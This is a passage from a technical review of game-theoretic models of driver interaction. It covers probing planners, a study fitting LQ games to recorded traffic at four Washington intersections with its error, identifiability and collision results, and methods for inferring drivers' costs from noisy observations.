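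They partly address this by keeping collision avoidance in the reward. In the user study, the car moved back into its own lane when the driver turned out to be distracted, braked less sharply in front of such drivers, and backed out of the intersection to make room. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues later wrote in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) that the usual alternative, treating human drivers as moving obstacles, makes cars physically safe but also defensive and hard for other people to interpret.

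In *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) measured this trade-off in the CARLA simulator. Their car had to leave a blocked lane, and it could move half a metre towards the next lane to show its intention. They compared their planner, with and without a reward for information, with an existing planner that predicts other cars' paths and waits for a safe gap. Each figure in the table comes from 50 runs.

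| Cars in the other lane | Measure | With information reward | Without it | Existing planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time to merge | 5.5 s | 7.0 s | 20.1 s |
| 1 | Collisions | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | Time to merge | 7.5 s | 9.0 s | 24.7 s |
| 2 | Collisions | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| 6 | Time to merge | 10.2 s | 12.6 s | 31.5 s |
| 6 | Collisions | 8% | 12% | 4% |

Over all 150 runs, the car with the information reward collided 7 times, the car without it 15 times, and the car using the existing planner 3 times. Seeking information seems to have made an assertive car safer, though the numbers are small. The cautious existing planner was safer still, but it was about three times as slow, and with six other cars it failed to merge in time in 16% of runs, compared with 6%. Dai and colleagues suggest explicitly limiting the probability of a collision, or leaving the steering to a controller that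 checks for collisions.

Hu and Fisac's planner limits probing to what improves the car's own expected performance. This prevents pointless probes, but the planner doesn't account for frightening the other driver unless the designer adds a penalty for it. They suggest that the method could be adapted to include consideration for others. In their tests, they only penalised collisions, which doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid them. They list two stronger options: a limit on the probability of a collision, and a shield, which is a separate safety system that overrides the planner when danger is imminent.

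Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, had already designed a planner that anticipates when such a shield would intervene and tries to avoid those situations. In simulations with human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, it did better than a planner that ignored the shield. Replaying recorded trajectories can test a safeguard, but it cannot show how people would respond to a probe, because the recorded drivers do not react to the simulated car.

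## Recorded traffic at four Washington intersections

Most tests of game models so far have simulated the other drivers as players of the game that the method assumes. Real drivers are a harder test. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (October 2026), Khakpour, Li, Beigi and Nie fit an LQ-based game to vehicles filmed in Washington, D.C., then predict the paths of vehicles they left out of the fit.

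### The recordings

The data come from *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM) Foggy Bottom Trajectories*, a public dataset from the US Federal Highway Administration. Twelve fixed cameras filmed four intersections between 3 and 5 p.m. on a sunny weekday, and the dataset gives each road user's position ten times a second. Three of the intersections have traffic lights, but the data do not include when the lights changed. A test vehicle with automated driving was on the road, so some drivers may have reacted to it.

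Khakpour and colleagues cut the recordings into cases. Each case follows one vehicle from about three seconds before it enters an intersection to two seconds after it leaves. A case typically lasts eight seconds and includes up to five other vehicles nearby. They fitted the game to 370 cases with 819 vehicles and kept 42 cases with 96 vehicles for testing. Only 116 of the 819 vehicles were at the intersection without lights. The game leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, so a driver who waits for someone on a crosswalk seems to stop for no reason.

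### Ten parameters per driver

The vehicles follow the kinematic bicycle model. A driver's cost rises with departures from a desired speed and from the lane route, with acceleration and steering, and with following another vehicle too closely. A conflict term penalises being on a collision course, and a contact barrier penalises nearly touching another vehicle. Further terms penalise ending the plan in the wrong place, at the wrong speed or at the wrong angle.

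Seven of the ten parameters concern the driver alone: the desired speed and the weights on keeping to that speed, acceleration, steering, final position, final speed and final heading. The other three are the weights on keeping a gap and avoiding conflicts, and the driver's delay in perceiving other vehicles.

### A game solver inside a search

Given a set of parameters, the iterative LQ method for games predicts everyone's path. The error for one vehicle is the root-mean-square distance between its predicted and recorded positions at the same instants. A predicted vehicle that follows the right path at 10 m/s but one second late therefore has an error of 10 metres.

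A separate algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, searches for parameters that make this error small. It fits a smooth statistical model to the errors of the parameter sets tried so far, then uses that model to choose the next set. Khakpour and colleagues adjusted one vehicle at a time and re-solved the whole game for each attempt. They made 28 attempts per vehicle in each of two rounds, which comes to about 46,000 games.

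The LQ step supplies predictions but no likelihood. Levine and Koltun, and Mehr and colleagues, used the curvature of the cost function to calculate how much a driver's actions should vary. The Washington study models drivers as optimising exactly, and its search returns one best value per parameter, with no posterior. One could turn the squared distances into a likelihood by assuming independent Gaussian errors, but the correlation between successive errors was typically 0.96. At that correlation, the 79 positions in a typical window carry about as much information as one or two independent ones. Khakpour and colleagues therefore compared whole cases instead of single moments in their significance tests.

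### Repairs for costs that are not convex

An LQ game needs smooth costs that curve upwards, but realistic driving costs have corners and ridges, so the solver first smooths them. It replaces max(z, 0), for example, with w log(1 + exp(z/w)), which is nearly the same unless z is within a few widths w of zero. Conditions such as "in the same lane" become Gaussian bumps. The heading error becomes 2 sin(Δθ/2), so that a difference of 359 degrees counts as one degree.

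Smoothing does not remove downward curvature. Many of the terms have the form φ(r(x)), where r measures how far something is from what the driver wants and φ is convex. The second derivative of such a term is

φ″(r) ∇r ∇rᵀ + φ′(r) ∇²r.

Only the second part can curve downwards. The solver uses the exact gradient and the Gauss–Newton approximation, which keeps only the first part.

Suppose a driver wants to stay 5 metres from another vehicle but is 4 metres directly behind it, and the cost is ½r², where r is the shortfall in metres. The cost has a curvature of 1 along the line between the vehicles and −0.25 across it, because moving to either side increases the distance. The Gauss–Newton approximation replaces −0.25 with zero. The solver can still make the driver drop back, but it loses the information that moving left or right would also help.

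For a single driver, this changes how the solver searches but not which plans it can converge to, since the gradient is exact. In a game, it can also change the solution, because the curvatures determine the gains. The gains describe how each driver would respond if another moved, and every driver plans around those responses.

The remaining repairs keep the iterations stable. Like Todorov and Li's method for a single agent, the solver adds a positive constant to the curvature of each driver's controls and raises that constant after a failed attempt. If a control would exceed its limit, such as braking at 6 m/s², the solver fixes it at the limit and solves for the others. It then tries half of the planned change, a quarter, and so on down to 1/32, and takes the largest step that does not raise the sum of all drivers' costs or make the trajectories change abruptly.

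Using the sum as a test is a compromise, because a game's equilibrium does not generally minimise it. In the example of two agents pushing the same point, a solver that started from the plan with the lowest total cost would have to raise the sum to reach the equilibrium. None of the repairs guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Laine and colleagues point out that a game with non-convex costs may have none.

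### Checking the solutions against the original costs

When Khakpour and colleagues gave the solver only the routes of the 96 test vehicles, it converged for 79. It reached the limit of 100 iterations for 6 and stalled for 11 because no step lowered the sum. With known end locations and a planning horizon of 15 seconds, it converged for 68. The median computing time with routes only was 2.1 seconds per case, rising from 1.9 seconds for two vehicles to 10.4 seconds for four.

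Convergence does not prove that the result is an equilibrium. The researchers therefore took each driver in turn, held the other drivers' controls fixed, and used a general-purpose optimiser to look for a cheaper plan under the full cost function, without the LQ approximation. Let J be the driver's cost in the solution and J_min the lowest cost the optimiser found. The relative gap is

(J − J_min) / |J|.

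In converged games, the median gap was below one in a million, and 93–94% of drivers could not save more than 1%. Across all games, including those that had not converged, the share was 86–89%. When each driver planned against fixed predictions of the others, it was only 58–60%.

The check has two limitations. The optimiser started only from the solution and two slightly changed versions, so it could easily miss a better plan in which the vehicles go in a different order. The check also holds the others' controls fixed, whereas in a feedback equilibrium the others would react. In the example of the two pushing agents, an exact feedback equilibrium has a gap of about 0.06% and would pass the 1% test, but a solution with somewhat wrong gains might pass too.

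### From one metre to seven

The fitted game reproduced the paths of the 819 vehicles with a mean error of 1.00 m. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written driving rules, had a mean error of 1.46 m after the same kind of fitting. These errors are small partly because each driver had their own parameters, fitted to a few seconds of their driving, and because the game's inputs included where and when each vehicle's recording ended.

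For the test vehicles, Khakpour and colleagues used average parameters for each of six groups, defined by the type of intersection and whether the vehicle turned left, turned right or went straight. They then withheld more and more information:

| What the game received | Vehicles | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Own parameters, end location and arrival time | 819 fitted | 1.00 m |
| Group averages, end location and arrival time | 96 held out | 2.47 m |
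| Group averages, end location | 96 held out | 4.33 m |
| Group averages, route only | 96 held out | 7.42 m |

An observer or a simulator would face the situation in the last row. Its error of 7.42 m is large, because the vehicles covered only about 27 m during the window at their recorded average speed of 3.2 m/s. About 90% of the squared error lay along the path, so the game usually predicted the path correctly but got the timing wrong.

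### Comparison with other models

The comparison included Wu and colleagues' sampling method for inverse reinforcement learning and two variants of the game. In the independent variant, each driver plans against fixed predictions of the others. In the cooperative variant, all drivers jointly minimise the sum of their costs. The last column shows errors from a ten-fold cross-validation, in which Khakpour and colleagues predicted each tenth of the 370 fitting cases with averages from the other nine tenths.

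| Model | Fit | Held out, end location known | Held out, route only | Cross-validation, route only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.00 m | 4.33 m | 7.42 m | 7.45 m |
| Independent | 1.03 m | 4.41 m | 7.79 m | 7.78 m |
| Cooperative | 1.05 m | 4.09 m | 7.91 m | 7.77 m |
| Sampling | – | 4.16 m | 8.03 m | 8.38 m |
| SUMO | 1.46 m | 4.10 m | 11.69 m | 11.06 m |

In the cross-validation, the game was more accurate than SUMO by 3.61 m, than the sampling method by 0.93 m, than the independent variant by 0.33 m, and than the cooperative variant by 0.32 m. All four differences were statistically significant. When the models received the end location, no difference in position error was statistically significant.

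The two variants use the same dynamics, cost terms and solver as the game, so comparing them with it gives the clearest evidence on whether drivers anticipate one another. The game's error was lower than the independent variant's by 0.47 m for vehicles with another one nearby and by 0.07 m for the rest, as one would expect if drivers do anticipate one another. But 0.47 m is only about 6% of the error. The three versions fitted the recordings almost equally well, so one could not have told from the fit alone which assumption about the drivers was better.

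The lead over the sampling method is harder to interpret, because that method learned one reward for all drivers and also assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity. The single reward probably explains little of the difference, since replacing the game's six group averages with one average for all drivers raised the game's error by only 0.13 m.

Drivers may also play different kinds of games. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) measured the timing of reactions in recorded traffic and found that vehicles adjust at the same time in some encounters, take turns in others, and have a lasting leader and follower in others. The Washington game treats every encounter as simultaneous.

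### Sources of the error

The LQ approximation seems to account for little of the 7.42 m. Most solutions passed the check against the full costs, and the game's advantage over SUMO and the two variants was about the same in cases where every driver's gap was below 1%. A wrong passing order is the main error from the LQ step that could have gone unnoticed. The game reproduced the recorded order in 7 of 8 pairs of held-out vehicles whose paths crossed, but Khakpour and colleagues had given it the arrival times, which largely reveal which vehicle went first.

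Averaging the drivers causes a clearer error. If half of a group yields and half goes, a driver with the group's average parameters can only do one or the other. When only the route was known, drivers with average parameters travelled at 3.72 m/s instead of the recorded 3.20 m/s, which puts them more than 4 metres too far ahead after 8.4 seconds, the average length of a test window. Their speeds also had only 81% of the recorded spread. When the researchers gave each vehicle all the parameters of one randomly chosen driver from its group, the average speed was 3.00 m/s and the spread rose to 92%. The position error fell to 7.04 m, but this improvement was not significant.

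The light phases and pedestrians are missing because of limits in the data and the model's scope, so a better solver would not correct these omissions. Khakpour and colleagues attribute part of the timing error to the lights but do not estimate how much.

The interaction terms in the cost function reduced the fitting error from 1.03 to 0.88 m for vehicles that had another vehicle nearby. The perception delay, with a median of 1.31 seconds, accounted for 0.05 m of that reduction. Neither the interaction terms nor the delay significantly improved predictions for the test vehicles. The researchers conclude that the delay is a personal trait that an average cannot represent, and they set it to zero in all predictions.

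### Which parameters the recordings determine

To test identifiability, Khakpour and colleagues took 120 of the fitted vehicles and varied one parameter at a time over nine values, solving the game again for each. They call a parameter non-identifiable for a driver if the error does not rise by at least 5 cm or 5%, whichever is larger, on either side of the fitted value. They included the end location and arrival time as inputs, as in the fitting. The last column shows how much each parameter can change the error without those two inputs.

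| Parameter | Drivers for whom it is not identifiable | Median range of the error, end withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping the desired speed | 0% | 0.96 m |
| Desired speed | 37% | 6.65 m |
| Weight on steering | 50% | 0.12 m |
| Weight on acceleration | 6% | 0.94 m |
| Weight on final position | 5% | 1.77 m |
| Weight on final speed | 23% | 0.40 m |
| Weight on final heading | 96% | 0.00 m |
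| Weight on keeping a gap | 21% | 1.61 m |
| Weight on avoiding conflicts | 71% | 0.06 m |
| Perception delay | 50% | 0.28 m |

The desired speed has by far the largest effect on predictions, but the fitting often determines it poorly, because a vehicle that must be at a given place at a given time has little freedom in its speed. This may be why the fitted desired speed at the traffic lights was highest for vehicles turning right, at 8.6 m/s, compared with 7.3 m/s for vehicles going straight. Right-turning vehicles also had the highest steering weight, which may have offset an unrealistic speed.

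The test is lenient because it requires the error to rise on only one side. With the end withheld, the error had a clear minimum for only 21% of drivers when the researchers varied the weight on keeping the desired speed, and for 10–12% when they varied the weight on acceleration or final position. Varying one parameter at a time also cannot reveal pairs of parameters that compensate for each other.

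The conflict weight was not identifiable for 71% of the 55 drivers whose path crossed or joined another's, because the vehicles stayed too far apart. The conflict term falls with the predicted separation d, in metres, as exp(−d²/18). It is 0.61 at 3 metres, 0.011 at 9 metres and below 0.0001 at 13 metres, and the typical separation was between 9 and 13 metres. Among vehicles going straight, the median fitted weight was 199 at the intersection without lights and 68 at the others, but this difference is weak evidence that drivers at the intersection without lights cared more about conflicts. The comparison also relies on the kind of overconfident point estimates that Jain and colleagues warn against.

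Simpler traffic models have the same problem. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, studied four formulas for how a driver follows the vehicle in front. In one of them, the acceleration is

k₁(s − τv) + k₂(u − v),

where s is the gap, v the driver's speed, u the speed of the vehicle in front and τ the desired time gap. If both vehicles travel at a steady 10 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, τ must be 1.5 seconds. But the acceleration is zero for every k₁ and k₂, so the observer learns nothing about how strongly the driver reacts until the vehicle in front changes speed.

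Wang and colleagues proved that all four formulas are structurally identifiable, at least locally, meaning that almost any starting state and a suitably varied motion of the front vehicle determine their parameters. Practical identifiability, which concerns a particular recording with measurement errors, was much rarer. In the situation they tested, each formula had clearly different parameter sets that fitted equally well within a small error.

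### Collisions in tighter traffic

A weight that hardly affects recorded traffic can still matter when a simulator creates tighter encounters. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in each pair in time, so that both would arrive within two seconds of each other. This gave 93 scenarios. The game controlled both vehicles and replanned every half second.

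| Conflict weight | Steering weight | Contact barrier | Collisions | Median smallest gap | Median peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Group average | Elliptical | 43% | 0.39 m | 2.51 m/s² |
| 1,000 | Group average | Elliptical | 12% | 2.11 m | 1.86 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 100 | Elliptical | 12% | 2.36 m | 1.54 m/s² |
| 1,000 | 100 | Rectangular, 100 times stiffer | 0% | 2.18 m | 1.69 m/s² |

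With the higher conflict weight, vehicles adjusted earlier and so braked less sharply. The remaining collisions happened because the elliptical barrier has a maximum penalty, and close to contact a driver incurred a smaller total penalty by accepting it than by braking. The stiffer barrier prevented every collision without leaving any vehicles stuck, though more games stopped at the 50-iteration limit.

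The 43% collision rate applies when every driver has a conflict weight of 100. With the group averages from the fitting, 28% to 35% of scenarios ended in a collision, depending on the steering weight. Both results are weak evidence about Washington's drivers, because no two vehicles in the held-out recordings came within 2 metres of each other, measured between their centres. The 93 scenarios also come from only 12 pairs.

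The researchers propose taking the identifiable parameters from the recordings and setting the other two, the steering weight and the conflict weight, from safety and comfort targets. The recordings do contain the missing information about the steering weight. A weight of 100 gives a median peak sideways acceleration of 1.89 m/s² in turns, within the middle half of the recorded values (1.15 to 2.04 m/s²). Position errors barely reflect this weight because it affects how smoothly a vehicle turns more than where it goes. The recordings don't support the conflict weight of 1,000 in the same way. The researchers chose it based on how simulated drivers should behave, so an observer should not read it as a preference of real drivers. Together, the two settings slightly improved predictions in the cross-validation, reducing the error from 7.45 to 7.29 m.

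### Inferring costs from partial observations

The Washington study uses only positions, although knowing the drivers' controls would also help an observer infer their cost functions. Calculating controls from positions magnifies small errors. One pixel in the Washington videos is 1.9 cm wide. If each position were off by about that much, independently of the others, accelerations calculated from positions a tenth of a second apart would be off by about 4.6 m/s², which is more than a driver normally uses.

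Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, avoid this by estimating the costs, states and controls together. They look for the combination that makes the measurements most probable, while requiring the trajectories to form an open-loop equilibrium under the estimated costs. This requirement rules out most of the jerky paths that fitting the noise would otherwise produce. The game does not have to be LQ, but even when it is, the search can get stuck in a local optimum.

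They compared this with an earlier approach that first reconstructs the path and then looks for costs that make it as close as possible to an equilibrium. They tested both methods on 880 simulated recordings of two vehicles avoiding each other, with different amounts of noise. For 104 recordings, or 218 when the vehicles' speeds were missing, the earlier approach produced costs for which the game could not be solved, while the new method never did. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations in Dynamic Games*, extended the new method to learn and predict during the encounter.

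In the 2021 paper, Peters and colleagues argued that searches that treat the solver as a black box become intractable when there are many states or unknowns, because each attempt requires a full solution. The Washington search also treats the solver as a black box, but it was feasible because it adjusted one vehicle at a time and ran offline.

Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations and Incomplete Trajectories*, use the LQ approximation to guide the search for weights. After solving the game for the current weights, they hold the final linear dynamics and quadratic cost terms fixed and calculate how the solution of that LQ game would change with the weights. This ignores that new weights would also change the trajectory and therefore the approximation. In their tests, the resulting search direction still almost always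 improved the fit.

In one simulated test, a leader guided another vehicle to a lane. The observer saw noisy positions and headings but no speeds, and saw nothing for 9 of the 40 time steps. The inferred cost functions predicted trajectories from new starting points better than the ones inferred by Peters and colleagues' open-loop method. However, the simulated vehicles were playing a feedback equilibrium, which favours a method designed for feedback equilibria.

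Li, Chiu and colleagues also show that behavior in an exactly LQ game can have several explanations. Two players push a point along a line in two steps. At each step, player 1's penalty is Q₁x² + u₁² and player 2's is Q₂x² + 2u₂², and both are also penalized for the final position. The weights Q₁ = 1, Q₂ = 1 and Q₁ = ½, Q₂ = 2 give the same path from every starting point, for example from 1 to 0.34 to 0.14. The second pair of weights swaps the players' roles, so player 1 begins with a push of 0.21 and player 2 with 0.45, instead of the reverse. An observer would have to see the individual pushes to tell the two pairs apart. This particular swap would not arise between two cars, since each has its own position, but the example shows that ambiguity can remain without any approximation error.

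*Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2025) describes the whole set of costs that would produce given equilibrium policies in LQ games with Gaussian noise. It also bounds the error introduced by estimating those policies from a limited number of trajectories. A follow-up, *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026), adds constraints and reports experiments in which costs inferred for one robot system transferred to another with similar dynamics. The follow-up leaves the conditions under which the costs are identifiable to future work.
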